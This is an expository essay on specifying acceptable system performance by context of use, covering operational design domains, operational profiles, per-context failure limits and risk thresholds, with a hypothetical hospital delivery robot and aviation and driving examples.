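# Specifying acceptable system performance across contexts of use

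## What it means to specify a system by context

A context-based specification lists the sets of circumstances in which a system will operate and defines, for each set, the acceptable behaviour and how much it may vary. Engineers write such specifications because performance usually depends on circumstances. A car needs more road to stop on ice than on dry asphalt, and an aircraft handles differently after an engine fails. A single requirement for all circumstances tends to be too strict for the hard ones or too loose for the easy ones. Testers measure the system against the specification, the developer bases a safety argument on it, and a regulator can use it to decide whether to accept the product and for which uses.

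In an invented example, a hospital delivery robot carries supplies along corridors. When a person steps in front of it, the robot must stop within 0.8 m, and it may exceed that limit in at most 1 stop in 1,000. The corridors can be quiet, busy or crowded and the floor dry or wet, which gives six contexts. On dry floors, quiet corridors account for 50% of all stops, busy ones for 30% and crowded ones for 10%. On wet floors, the shares are 5%, 4% and 1%. Engineers call such a set of frequencies an operational profile.

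### The basic terms

*Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (International Organization for Standardization, 2018), a usability standard, defines context of use as the "combination of users, goals and tasks, resources, and environment". The environment includes social and organisational surroundings as well as physical ones, so the robot's context includes the visitors and the cleaning rota as well as the floor. The standard treats usability as an outcome of using a product in a particular context, not an attribute of the product alone. The same is true of safety. A machine's condition is also part of the context, since worn brakes change what the robot can do on any floor. *Setting AI in context* (Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues, 2022), a case study of automated driving, cites a definition from computing research that likewise includes the system's capabilities.

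A context is a region inside a wider domain, for which the literature often uses two terms. The operational domain (OD) is the full range of conditions in which a whole product should work. The operational design domain (ODD) is the range for which engineers designed one automated function, such as motorway driving, or in aviation one machine-learning component, though published definitions of the ODD vary.

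Behaviour is what an observer could record the system doing, here the robot's movement after a person appears. A performance measure turns behaviour into a quantity, such as braking distance in metres. An acceptance criterion is a checkable statement about that quantity, such as that the distance is 0.8 m or less. Permitted variation is how far, or how often, behaviour may depart from its target and still be acceptable, which for the robot is 1 stop in 1,000. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, Shaw (2026) gives a similar requirement for software, that latency stay at or below 10 milliseconds 90% of the time. She argues more broadly that context determines which properties of a system matter and how much confidence its users need in each one.

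Confidence differs from permitted variation, though the two are easy to confuse because both often appear as percentages. Confidence is how well people know a property of the robot, such as its miss rate. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, draw on long experience with safety-critical software to make this distinction. For example, an engineer might put the probability of a critical failure below one in a billion per hour and be 95% confident in that figure.

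Assurance is both the work of earning confidence in a system and the result of that work. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the final draft of a standard, defines it as "grounds for justified confidence" in a claim. An assurance case presents those grounds as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a stated claim about the system holds in a stated context.

Certification is formal acceptance by an authorised body that a system meets set requirements. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard vocabulary for testing and certification, reserves the word for statements by a third party, which is independent of the supplier and has no interest in using the product. It calls a supplier's own statement a declaration. Both kinds of statement have a scope, so a certificate for the robot on dry floors does not support running it on wet ones. Even within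 its scope, a certificate is not by itself a legal guarantee.

### The form of the specification

Written out in full, a context-based specification contains:

- a set *C* of contexts;
- for each context *c* in *C*, a set *A*(*c*) of acceptable behaviours, with a limit on how often or how far behaviour may fall outside that set;
- a rule for circumstances outside *C*.

If *b* is the system's behaviour on one occasion and *ε*(*c*) is the permitted rate of departures, the limit on frequency is

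P(*b* ∉ *A*(*c*) | *c*) ≤ *ε*(*c*), for every *c* in *C*.

Given that the system is in context *c*, the probability of unacceptable behaviour is at most *ε*(*c*). A limit on distance has the form d(*b*, *A*(*c*)) ≤ *δ*(*c*), where d measures how far the behaviour *b* is from the nearest acceptable one. A specification can use both limits, so that the robot may occasionally overrun its 0.8 m but never by more than a fixed margin. In the illustration, *C* has six members, *A*(*c*) contains every stop of 0.8 m or less, and *ε*(*c*) is 1 in 1,000 in every context. The limits can differ between contexts, and a hospital might well want a stricter one where the corridors are crowded.

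The parts of this statement appear in published definitions, but seldom all together. Heyn and colleagues describe a contextual requirement as a pair consisting of the desired behaviour and the state of the surroundings in which the requirement applies. Weyns and Andersson (2023), in *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain*, define a system's operational design domain (ODD) as the set of all points (*u*, *c*) at which the system, in context *c*, delivers a level of usefulness *u* that satisfies its requirements and constraints. Their example is a network of battery-powered sensors that can carry 30 packets of data a second under light radio interference (0 to −10 decibels on their scale) but only 10 a second at −30 decibels. A demand for 20 packets a second is therefore inside the domain in the first case and outside it in the second, so judging whether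 the network is good enough requires knowing the interference. Weyns and Andersson add that the boundary of a real system's domain is often difficult or impossible to draw completely.

Their set has no term for occasional failure, but the ISO/IEC/IEEE draft does. In the draft, a claim limits both the values of a property and the uncertainty about whether they stay within those limits, under stated conditions and for a stated duration. The duration is worth including because a braking requirement that holds for a new robot may not hold after a year of wear. The specification should either set a period or treat wear as part of the context.

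The third part of the specification covers circumstances outside *C*. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) builds its assurance process on a top-level claim that begins "While operating within its defined scope". Read literally, such a claim requires nothing of the system once it leaves that scope, so a robot that drove at full speed down an unlit service tunnel would not violate it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a stronger type, the "envelope-constrained claim", under which the system must also detect that it has left its validated limits and then halt, reduce its functions or hand over to a human. The third part of the specification sets the same kind of requirement, and engineers call the specified response a fallback.

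### Why an average is not enough

As first stated, the robot's braking requirement could limit misses to 1 in 1,000 across all stops taken together or within each context separately. Suppose the robot misses in 1 of every 20 stops in crowded, wet corridors and never anywhere else. Over 100,000 stops, the counts are as follows.

| Context | Stops | Misses allowed at 1 in 1,000 | Actual misses |
|---|---|---|---|
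| Quiet, dry | 50,000 | 50 | 0 |
| Busy, dry | 30,000 | 30 | 0 |
| Crowded, dry | 10,000 | 10 | 0 |
| Quiet, wet | 5,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Busy, wet | 4,000 | 4 | 0 |
| Crowded, wet | 1,000 | 1 | 50 |
| All contexts | 100,000 | 100 | 50 |

The overall miss rate is the average of the rates in the six contexts, each weighted by its share of stops. Here it is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. This is half the overall limit, even though the robot's miss rate in crowded, wet corridors is fifty times that limit.

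An overall limit also protects people least in the rarest contexts. If no other context has any misses, a context with share *w* can have a miss rate as high as 0.001/*w* without breaking the overall limit. That maximum is 1 in 500 for quiet, dry corridors and 1 in 10 for crowded, wet ones.

The overall figure depends on the building as well as the robot. The same robot would fail the overall limit in a hospital where more than 2% of its stops fall in crowded, wet corridors. Setting a limit for each context avoids this problem. If the miss rate is at or below 1 in 1,000 in every context, then so is the overall rate, however the stops are divided among contexts.

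A hospital still needs the overall rate to estimate how many misses to expect in a year, and a specification can set an overall limit alongside the separate ones. But the average doesn't show who bears the risk. Here, the risk falls on people in the most crowded corridors, where a robot that overruns is also more likely to hit someone.

The harder objection is that the result of a test by context depends on how the engineer divides the contexts. If the specification had treated all wet floors as one context, the miss rate on them would have been 50 in 10,000, or 1 in 200, which still fails but looks much milder. If the only contexts had been "crowded" and "not crowded", the miss rate in crowded corridors would have been 50 in 11,000, or 1 in 220. And if every stop were its own context, each miss rate would be either zero or 100%, and any machine that ever missed would fail. The method therefore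 needs a reason for dividing the circumstances one way rather than another.

### Environment, requirements and hazards

In traditional safety engineering, that reason comes from the hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby set out the usual sequence for a system such as an autopilot. Engineers first describe the environment, which includes the aeroplane, its aerodynamics, the weather, the sensors and how they fail, and the people involved. Next they write the system requirements, mainly as effects on that environment. For example, in altitude-hold mode, the autopilot must keep the aeroplane's altitude within a certain range. In hazard analysis, they then examine the environment and requirements together for circumstances that could lead to harm, such as the nose pitching down without a command.

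Engineers derive safety requirements from the hazards. These requirements constrain the system and set acceptable failure rates. Engineers must then validate the requirements by establishing that they remove or reduce every hazard. They repeat these steps because a remedy can introduce new hazards. For instance, a fire-suppression system in the electronics bay can itself fail. Design, construction, verification against the safety requirements and the assurance case all depend on these first steps.

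The sequence explains the robot's six contexts. The danger arises when the robot is moving, a person steps out at short range and the tyres have too little grip. Wetness and crowding can both contribute to that event, though neither is dangerous while the robot is parked. The colour of the walls, as far as anyone knows at the start, has no effect on it. Osborne and Hawkins, in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, followed this approach with real robots that they were developing at the University of York to carry small packages around an office. They began with a coarse description of the building and added detail only where safety analysis called for it. They point out that the source of moisture, whether rain or a spillage, may not matter as long as the analyst allows for water on the surface where the robot drives.

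Requirements in this sense concern the world, not the machine. Zave, looking back on a 1997 paper she wrote with Michael Jackson, says that for requirements, the environment is "the only thing". Shaw retells an accident that resulted from confusing the two. A computer controlling a chemical reactor had instructions to leave all controlled variables as they were if a fault occurred. The system engineers meant the reactor's temperature and pressure, but the programmers took the phrase to mean software values such as the valve setting. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened the valve that admitted the catalyst, so the valve stayed open and the reactor overheated.

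Bloomfield and Rushby argue that it makes no sense to discuss a mechanism's safety apart from an environment, because that is where the hazards lie. They observe that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and assesses software only as part of a particular function in a particular aeroplane. They also hold that no modern aircraft accident has been caused by a failure to verify software against its safety requirements, and that the failures trace back to the validation of those requirements and the steps before it. Their example is the Boeing 737 crashes involving MCAS, an automatic flight-control function whose developers had not dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a fault in a single sensor. If they are right, the greatest danger for a context-based specification is a context that nobody thought to include, or one with the wrong limit.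 The description of the contexts can also go out of date, for example when a hospital lays a smoother floor and so changes the robot's wet contexts. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* requires the description to stay correct throughout the system's operational life.

Several fields arrived at this form of specification under different names. In nuclear engineering, a plant's design basis is the worst environmental challenges it must withstand, and its protection envelopes bound its pressure, temperature and flows. Car makers use the term operational design domain (ODD), military aviation uses levels of flying qualities, earthquake engineers use performance objectives and drug manufacturers use design space. In software, Parnas and Madey (1995) showed how to document the essential properties of a computer system as mathematical relations, and *Correct-by-construction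 requirement decomposition* (2019) treats a system as a relation between allowable inputs and acceptable outputs. *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (2026) uses "operational envelope" for the declared range of acceptable behaviours in a given operating environment.

These terms share a form but are not interchangeable. A nuclear protection envelope bounds physical conditions in the plant, whereas the envelope in the OB-CAIE method bounds behaviour. In the broad sense, an operational envelope is the combined region of conditions and behaviour for which someone claims acceptable performance. Usage can differ even within one industry. When Heyn and colleagues interviewed 13 people who work on automated driving, none was entirely sure what a "context definition" describes. Two equated it with the ODD, while most regarded the ODD as one way of representing the context.

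## Describing the contexts of use

The robot's six contexts came from one hazard and two variables. Most real systems have many more variables, and someone has to decide which of them count, which combinations can occur and how often. The work falls into seven steps:

1. Fix the boundary of the system and its task.
2. List the variables that can change which behaviour is acceptable or how well the system performs.
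3. Give each variable a range or a set of values.
4. Rule out combinations that cannot occur.
5. Record which variables depend on one another.
6. Estimate how often each remaining context occurs.
7. State the exclusions, meaning the conditions in which the system must not operate.

The first step is to draw the system's boundary, which affects every later step. A jammed lift door is part of the robot's surroundings if the boundary includes only the vehicle, but a system fault if it also includes the lifts. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, sort an aircraft's variables partly by this boundary. Environmental parameters, such as air temperature, wind and ice, lie outside it, while operational parameters, such as altitude and pitch angle, lie inside. A third group, system health,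 covers whether the system must also work with worn parts and broken sensors. For the robot, the three groups would include lighting, speed and brake wear, respectively.

### Operational domains in driving and aviation

The term operational design domain (ODD) comes from driving automation. SAE J3016, the field's standard vocabulary, defines it as the conditions under which a given automated driving system, or one of its features, is specifically designed to function. These include restrictions on weather, place and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. BSI PAS 1883, a British specification from 2020, provides a taxonomy: a hierarchy of attributes from which developers can choose. ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, adds a common format for recording those choices. The taxonomy has three main branches: scenery (whatever stays in place),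 environmental conditions (including weather and connectivity) and dynamic elements (other road users and the vehicle itself).

Despite a shared taxonomy, definitions of the ODD still differ. Osborne and Hawkins collected six published definitions. One covers everything a vehicle can be exposed to on the road, another the conditions its designers built it for, and a third the conditions in which it can operate safely. These three sets of conditions are different. For example, a delivery robot might operate safely in a car park it was not designed for, and it might encounter a flooded corridor that it was neither designed for nor able to handle.

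Aviation uses the term ODD at a lower level. Kaakai and colleagues describe how engineers allocate the operational domain (OD) of the whole product to the layers of its design, much as they allocate requirements, so that each layer has its own ODD. The lowest layers are the machine-learning constituent, which groups one or more trained models with the software and hardware around them, and the trained model itself. A model's ODD may match the product's OD, be larger to make the model more robust, or be smaller to keep the design feasible. Engineers in driving associate the ODD with the whole vehicle, but in aviation one neural network may be outside its ODD while the aircraft is well within its OD.

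### A take-off envelope

Kaakai and colleagues illustrate the allocation with a flight envelope, the set of altitudes and speeds at which an aircraft should be able to fly. They give speed as a Mach number, the ratio of true airspeed to the local speed of sound. They allocate part of the envelope to a machine-learning component used during take-off.

| Region | Mach number | Altitude |
|---|---|---|
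| Component's ODD as specified | 0 to 0.4 | −1,300 to 15,000 ft |
| Component's ODD as operated, with cargo aircraft | 0 to 0.5 | −1,300 to 15,000 ft |
| Trained model's ODD | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 15,000 ft |

Some combinations within these limits cannot occur. For example, an aircraft at Mach 0 and 15,000 ft would be standing on a runway, and no airport has a runway that high. Take-offs below sea level are possible, but the model's region excludes them because there are too few data on them to train a model. The component around the model must therefore send those cases to another function.

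The second row results from an omitted variable. Heavier aircraft, such as cargo planes, often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. If the designers meant to leave these aircraft out, the specification should exclude them. Otherwise, a requirement is missing and will emerge in service. This omission is the easier kind to find because it produces speeds outside the stated range.

The omission of air temperature is harder to find. The speed of sound rises with temperature, so an aircraft at a given true airspeed has a lower Mach number in warm air than in cold. Kaakai and colleagues describe a case in which the model receives Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft but gives the response appropriate to Mach 0.225 at that altitude. Both points lie inside the region, so a check on speed and altitude would pass them. They call such data "novelty" and warn that monitoring in operation may never detect them. Engineers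 who knew which quantity to monitor would already have made it a parameter. Errors in preparing data can have a similar effect. If someone wrongly scales an altitude of 20,000 ft to 2,000 ft, an impossible take-off looks like an ordinary one.

### The domain as a table

*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) adapts the tables of ISO 34503 to aircraft. The case study is PYCASX, an experimental program that advises pilots how to avoid mid-air collisions. The program uses neural networks to compress large tables of precalculated advice. One part of it covers climbing and descending, and another covers turning.

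They first describe the users, tasks and operating scenarios in plain language. From this they derive a table for the whole system's OD, using existing collision avoidance standards and a layered checklist borrowed from driving. They then divide the system's functions among its components and derive a separate ODD for each machine-learning component. Each table row lists an attribute, whether it is included or excluded, its value and its unit. The ODD tables have two more columns, for the distribution of the values and the sensor that supplies them. The entries below show what changes between the two levels.

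| Variable | Whole system (OD) | Vertical-advice component (ODD) |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 10,000 to 66,000 ft | Difference between the two aircraft, −10,000 to 10,000 ft |
| Vertical speed | −5,000 to 5,000 ft/min | The same |
| Horizontal speed | 0 to 600 knots | Not listed |
| Adverse weather | Excluded | Not listed |
| Pilot's reaction time | Not listed | 0 s |
| GPS error | Not listed | None |

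The altitude row changes because the component uses the difference in height between the two aircraft, not their actual heights. The new limit follows from other rows. Two aircraft approaching each other vertically at 5,000 ft/min each close a 10,000 ft gap in 60 seconds, the longest warning time in the table. The last two rows are assumptions. No pilot reacts in 0 seconds. Earlier research used the same figure, but a safety argument based on this table would have to correct it or allow for the delay elsewhere. The table at least states the assumption where a reviewer can find it.

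Werner and colleagues compare their ODD with one that the MLEAP research consortium wrote for a similar system. The MLEAP ODD consists of six numerical ranges, while Werner and colleagues' table for horizontal advice has 18 attributes. One of the extra attributes is aircraft type, without which the training data could include helicopters, although the system is meant for aeroplanes. The comparison shows that a systematic procedure finds more attributes, but Werner and colleagues did not test whether the resulting network is safer.

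The format also has weaknesses. Developers assume that any attribute missing from the table has no effect on the system, and they are supposed to check that assumption later. Until they do, readers cannot tell whether a missing variable was forgotten or has no effect. Because the table allows every combination of the included values, it cannot state that the robot may travel at full speed on dry floors but only at half speed on wet ones. Werner and colleagues acknowledge that their format can represent only the union of all the ranges and cannot describe change over time. They could fill in the distribution column only for constants, because the other distributions depend on data not yet collected. The tables therefore work well for listing variables, ranges and exclusions, but they mostly leave out dependencies and frequencies.

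### What the system does there

A table of conditions also leaves out most of what the system does in them. Osborne and Hawkins define a "context of safe operation" with three parts. The operational domain model describes the surroundings, and when and for how long the system may operate. The autonomous capabilities are the functions the system can perform on its own. The operating scenarios are the actions and events through which it pursues its objectives.

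Their example is a driverless shuttle between an airport terminal and its car parks. If the shuttle's front-mounted lidar (a laser range sensor) fails, an analyst can judge the danger only by knowing what the shuttle is about to do, what is around it and how the two may interact, for instance at a pedestrian crossing. The parts of the description also affect one another. If the hospital robot becomes able to call a lift, its domain model must include lift doors and thresholds, and its scenarios must include reversing out while someone waits to get in.

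Osborne and Hawkins considered two ways to build the domain model. The first is to classify every conceivable object at the start, down to people's clothing and the texture of the furniture. They rejected this because it leads to requirements to recognise all those objects, which result in an over-engineered robot and algorithms that overfit their training data. For their own robot they chose the second way, which is to start with broad entries such as "dynamic objects" and "static objects". At that stage the robot need only detect an object and keep its distance. The safety analysis determines whether it must also tell a person from a trolley. After each design decision, such as the choice of a camera, they revise the context, repeat the safety analysis and update the requirements.

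Osborne and Hawkins argue that the ODD model can be as coarse as the safety analysis allows, but that the analysis itself must always be complete. Other researchers have instead treated the ODD as a way to limit the analysis to what is necessary. Osborne and Hawkins's principle is sound, but it demands a lot of analysts, who have fewer prompts to work from when the model is coarse. They propose the approach but do not compare it with the exhaustive alternative in a trial.

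### Deriving the domain from data

Experts can often state the range of each variable but find it much harder to say how the variables constrain one another. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) therefore builds the ODD from records of operation. Each record is a point in a space with one dimension per variable, and the method draws a boundary around the points.

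The algorithm first sets some records aside for calibration and merges any others that are too close together for the recording equipment to tell apart. It then centres a bell-shaped function, called a kernel, on each remaining record *xᵢ*. The kernel's value *αᵢ*(*x*) is 1 at the record and falls towards 0 with distance. The combined score of any condition *x* is

*α*(*x*) = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − *αᵢ*(*x*)).

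The score is close to 1 if *x* is very near one record or fairly near several. With *N* records, the maximum kernel width is √(ln *N*) times the median distance from a record to its nearest neighbour, and isolated records get narrower kernels. If engineers also supply conditions known to lie outside the domain, the algorithm finds the one with the highest score, shrinks the kernel that contributes most to it, and repeats until all of these conditions score below a chosen limit.

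A condition counts as inside the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, the algorithm scores the records it set aside and picks a value that should wrongly exclude at most a chosen share of future valid records, such as 10%. This guarantee holds only if future records resemble the ones set aside.

Christensen and colleagues tested the method on vertical and horizontal collision-avoidance systems whose domains they already knew, using 622,110 and 385,925 records respectively. They generated a million test points for each system, half drawn uniformly from the known ranges widened by 10%, and half made by slightly displacing actual records. At every threshold, more than 99% of the points the method accepted were inside the domain, compared with 79% of all test points for the vertical system and 74% for the horizontal one. But at the threshold meant to exclude 10% of valid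 records, the method accepted only 59% of the valid test points for the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal one. It rejected so many because the records did not cover large parts of the known domains, and the method does not accept conditions far from any record.

In a second test, the researchers made a hole in the domain by removing all vertical-system records in which the aircraft were within 300 ft of each other in height and at most 8 seconds from their closest approach. They then measured how often different methods accepted points from the hole.

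| Method | Excluded points wrongly accepted |
|---|---|
| Convex hull (the tightest shape without dents around the data) | 54.7% |
| Kernels | 4.2% |
| Kernels, with the excluded records supplied | 0.55% |

The convex hull fills the hole. The method also did far better than the hull on artificial domains shaped like a banana or two separate discs. These are better tests of whether it can recover dependencies between variables than the two aviation systems, whose known domains were boxes in which no variable constrained another. On a sparse artificial domain with five variables, a fixed threshold of 0.5 wrongly included 86% of the points outside the domain. Setting the threshold from held-out records excluded at least 93.6% of such points in every domain tested that way. Some standard statistical methods ranked points slightly better, and Christensen and colleagues do not claim that their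 method is more accurate. They value it because it always gives the same boundary from the same data, which makes it easier to audit.

The more basic limitation is that records cover the conditions a system has operated in, whether or not it is safe in them. Logs from the hospital would include the crowded, wet corridors where the robot misses 1 stop in 20, so the algorithm would place those corridors inside the domain. It would leave out a fire evacuation if none had happened yet. Christensen and colleagues therefore present the result as one piece of evidence that complements expert knowledge.

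### The domain as a probability distribution

None of these methods gives the operational profile. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) shows why a tester needs it, using an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94% accuracy. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. At Germany's ratio of about three dogs to four cats, the accuracy is 90.7%. Both testers ran their tests correctly, but neither result gives the classifier's accuracy in Germany.

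Wiesbrock's method starts from an ontology, a structured list of the things that can occur and their attributes. The modeller divides each attribute into classes, such as calm, weak, moderate and strong wind, and each possible combination of classes is a context. The modeller then uses weather records or railway statistics to enter how often each class occurs on its own, and describes the dependencies between attributes separately. These can be logical rules, such as no snow in warm weather, or approximate functions, such as a temperature that rises until midday and then falls.

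These entries do not yet determine how often two conditions occur together. In the illustration, 10% of the robot's stops are on wet floors and 11% are in crowded corridors, so the share of stops that are both could be anywhere from 0% to 10%. Treating the conditions as independent gives 0.10 × 0.11, or 1.1%, close to the 1% in the profile. But if cleaners mopped only when the corridors were crowded, the share would be 10%. With 1 miss in 20 such stops, the robot's overall miss rate would be 1 in 200, five times the overall limit instead of half of it. Wiesbrock gives the example of lightning and storms, which can occur separately but often occur together and then do more damage. Risk models that record only logical dependencies often leave this out.

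To fill the gap, his algorithm looks for a joint distribution that preserves the stated frequency of every class and otherwise stays as close as possible to the stated dependency. For temperature *T* and time of day *t*, linked by an approximate function *F*, it chooses the joint probabilities *p*(*T*, *t*) that minimise

Σ dist(*T*, *F*(*t*)) · *p*(*T*, *t*),

where dist measures how far a temperature is from the one expected at that hour. Mathematicians call this an optimal transport problem, and standard software solves it. A noise setting loosens the link where the real relationship is weak. The algorithm joins the results into a Bayesian network, a chain of conditional probabilities from which it can draw contexts at their modelled frequencies. It then turns each context into a concrete test case by picking values evenly within the classes, for example 87 km/h from a class that runs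 from 50 to 150 km/h.

Wiesbrock demonstrates the method on a simulated railway with weather, curved tracks, signals, road crossings, a station and a wood. The demonstration shows that one can write and maintain such a model for a fairly complex setting, but not that the resulting tests predict failures in service. He leaves a detailed trial on an AI system and a comparison with conventional methods to later work. Some of the frequencies are placeholders, and the simulated cars do not slow down as they approach the crossing. He reports that in earlier experiments even rough statistical models did much better than choosing combinations without regard to frequency.

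Drawing tests by frequency also leaves very few for the rare contexts. Of 1,000 stops drawn from the robot's profile, only about 10 would be in crowded, wet corridors. Wiesbrock deals with this by fixing the condition of interest and drawing everything else from its distribution given that condition. A tester can then run as many crowded, wet stops as are needed to reach the required confidence.

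The three approaches complement one another. Experts can name situations missing from the logs, such as a fire evacuation, and the logs can reveal combinations that the experts did not think of. A probabilistic model adds the frequencies, and its assumptions are explicit enough to compare with the logs. For the robot, it would be sensible to start with a list based on the hazards and correct it against the logs before estimating the profile.

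### How finely to divide

All of these methods still require someone to decide where one context ends and the next begins. Contexts that are too coarse mix different kinds of behaviour, as when a single "wet" context hid the robot's failures in crowded corridors. Wiesbrock proposes dividing contexts until the failure rate is likely to be the same for all cases within each one. He admits that this can hardly be done systematically with realistic resources, and recommends making the model as fine as one can.

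Following that advice soon leads to what Osborne and Hawkins call a "state explosion". Suppose the hospital in the illustration adds two variables, lighting (bright, dim or dark) and floor slope (level, gentle or steep). The 6 contexts become 6 × 3 × 3 = 54. Three more variables with three values each would make 1,458. The number of stops does not increase with the number of contexts. Of 100,000 stops, 1,000 take place in crowded, wet corridors. With 54 contexts, those 1,000 are divided among nine contexts, an average of 111 stops each. At a rate of 1 miss in 1,000, the expected number of misses in each context is about 0.1. A single miss would put a context over the limit, and a record with no misses would be very weak evidence that the system meets the limit there.

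Ruling out impossible combinations shortens the list of contexts, provided that they really are impossible. If the hospital's only steep slope is a ramp that staff are supposed to close whenever it is wet, nine of the 54 contexts should never occur. They still could, because the closure, unlike the absence of runways at 15,000 ft, depends on staff remembering it. The wet ramp therefore belongs among the exclusions, with a specified response in case the robot ends up on it anyway.

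Engineers can also replace several variables with the one quantity through which they act, as Werner and colleagues replaced two altitudes with their difference. Wetness and slope both affect the robot's stopping distance by changing how hard it can brake. Three classes of available braking could replace the six combinations of floor and slope, which would cut the 54 contexts to 27. Merging the combinations this way is justified only if wetness has no other effect. A wet floor also reflects light, and if the reflections interfere with its camera, the robot will brake late even with good grip. Engineers would need to test for that before merging the contexts, because afterwards the specification would no longer distinguish a wet floor from a steep one.

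## Setting acceptable performance and permitted variation

After engineers define the contexts, they need an acceptance criterion for each one. The initial requirement is usually too broad to check. For example, "The robot must not endanger anyone in the corridors" does not specify a behaviour, quantity or limit. Hazard analysis narrows this requirement to the robot's stopping distance when a person steps out, and the limits of 0.8 m and 1 miss in 1,000 make it checkable. The specification repeats or adjusts these limits for each of the six contexts.

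### From harm to a testable limit

Car makers do much the same under ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that can arise even when nothing in the vehicle has broken. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes the sequence. For each hazardous behaviour, the developer chooses a reason for accepting some risk and a benchmark to compare it with, then derives an acceptance criterion for the harm. That criterion is not tied to a test method, so the developer must translate it into validation targets, each with a clear pass or fail. For the robot, the criterion might be a maximum number of injuries a year, and a target that a tester can check would be at most 1 miss in 1,000 stops.

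Getting from one to the other takes three quantities. The expected harm per stop is

*R* = Σ *w*(*c*) · *p*(*c*) · *s*(*c*),

where *w*(*c*) is the share of stops in context *c*, *p*(*c*) is the probability of a miss there and *s*(*c*) is the average harm that a miss causes. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) proposes the same kind of sum for cars, taken over all the scenarios in the ODD. The hospital can count stops and test for misses, but it will have few data on *s*(*c*). Because an overrun is more likely to hurt someone in a crowd, equal miss rates don't mean equal harm, which is the main argument for a stricter limit there.

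*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) bases its safety argument on both "global" limits, which apply to the total risk, and "scenario-based" limits, which apply to particular situations. Checking a global limit requires data from real operation, so before launch the argument has to rely mostly on the scenario-based limits. The two kinds of limit also need common units. Published criteria may use deaths a year, severe accidents a year or simply a positive balance of risk, as *Risk Management Core* (2023) points out, and someone has to model how these measures relate to each other. ISO 21448 also permits qualitative criteria, although *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) observes that the standard heavily promotes quantitative ones.

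### Four bases for a threshold

These steps do not determine how much harm is tolerable. A specification can base that limit on a risk budget, a comparison with people or existing systems, graded levels of service, or a public decision.

A risk budget divides a total acceptable risk into shares. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) uses a "quantitative risk norm", which sets a minimum average time between accidents of each severity. Dividing the average time between encounters with pedestrians by that figure gives the highest acceptable probability of a collision per encounter. For example, if a pedestrian steps out every 10 hours and the norm allows one collision in 10 million hours, the car may hit at most one pedestrian in a million. The car then keeps its speed low enough to stay within that limit. *Safety integrity framework for automated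 driving* (2025) similarly reserves a share of the total for each hazard and turns it into numerical requirements on the parts of the system that control that hazard. This approach is attractive because the shares add up to an approved total and engineers can see which hazard uses most of it.

This approach has the same averaging problem. If *ε*(*c*) is the permitted miss rate in context *c*, the robot's budget has to satisfy Σ *w*(*c*) · *ε*(*c*) ≤ 0.001. A manufacturer could offer a limit of 1 in 2,000 in five of the contexts, stricter than the hospital asked for. Those five would use slightly less than half the budget and leave crowded, wet corridors with a permitted miss rate of just over 1 in 20. The robot that did so badly there would then comply. A manufacturer can also justify a looser limit for a dangerous context by underestimating how often it occurs. Developers know enough to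 propose the split, but whoever is responsible for the people in the corridors should approve it, with a ceiling for every context and an independent estimate of the operational profile.

Acceptable performance can be set by comparison with an existing system instead of as an absolute number. Data on the existing system are often available, and most people understand the comparison. Under a positive risk balance, a car with an automated driving system must cause fewer injuries and deaths than a state-of-the-art car with a human driver. Under the French railway principle GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good"), a new system must at least match the existing ones. UN and EU rules for automated driving both use human performance as the baseline, but *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) notes that only the EU text ties the criteria to the system's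 own ODD. Without that link, a developer can compare a machine that drives only on motorways in good weather with people who drive everywhere. Similarly, a hospital robot that works only at night would look better than porters who work through visiting hours.

People may still reject a system that outperforms its comparator. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) reviews the surveys. Most drivers rate themselves above average, so "safer than the average driver" does not sound like an improvement to them. Respondents in one experiment wanted automated cars to be much safer than human drivers. Pedestrians and cyclists viewed the cars more favourably than regular drivers did. Overall safety can also improve while risk shifts from one group to another, for instance from passengers to pedestrians, and the German Ethics Commission on automated driving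 has discussed how to weigh different kinds of risk. The people exposed to the system should therefore have a say in choosing the comparator, and the system should outperform it in each context of use.

Graded levels of service set several standards, as military aviation does for aircraft handling. For the robot, full service could mean prompt delivery, reduced service late delivery at a lower speed, and minimum service standing still and calling a porter. The stopping limit would stay the same at every level, and only the delivery time would be relaxed. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, suggest grading by importance. A system that reads traffic signs, for example, might need a higher score on stop signs than on parking signs. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, grade by autonomy. They argue that an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks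 by itself, may be a useful assistant if it succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably on the rest, because a person checks its work, but that the same agent would be unacceptable if nobody checked.

Graded performance levels suit systems that have to keep working in bad conditions, and they avoid a specification that requires either perfection or a shutdown. The ward staff should decide how much delay they can tolerate, and safety specialists should set the minimum acceptable performance. Developers can abuse the classification by labelling a difficult context "reduced service", or by calling a system an assistant because a hurried employee nominally approves its output. A cap on the share of time spent at each level, measured in use, limits the harm from such abuse.

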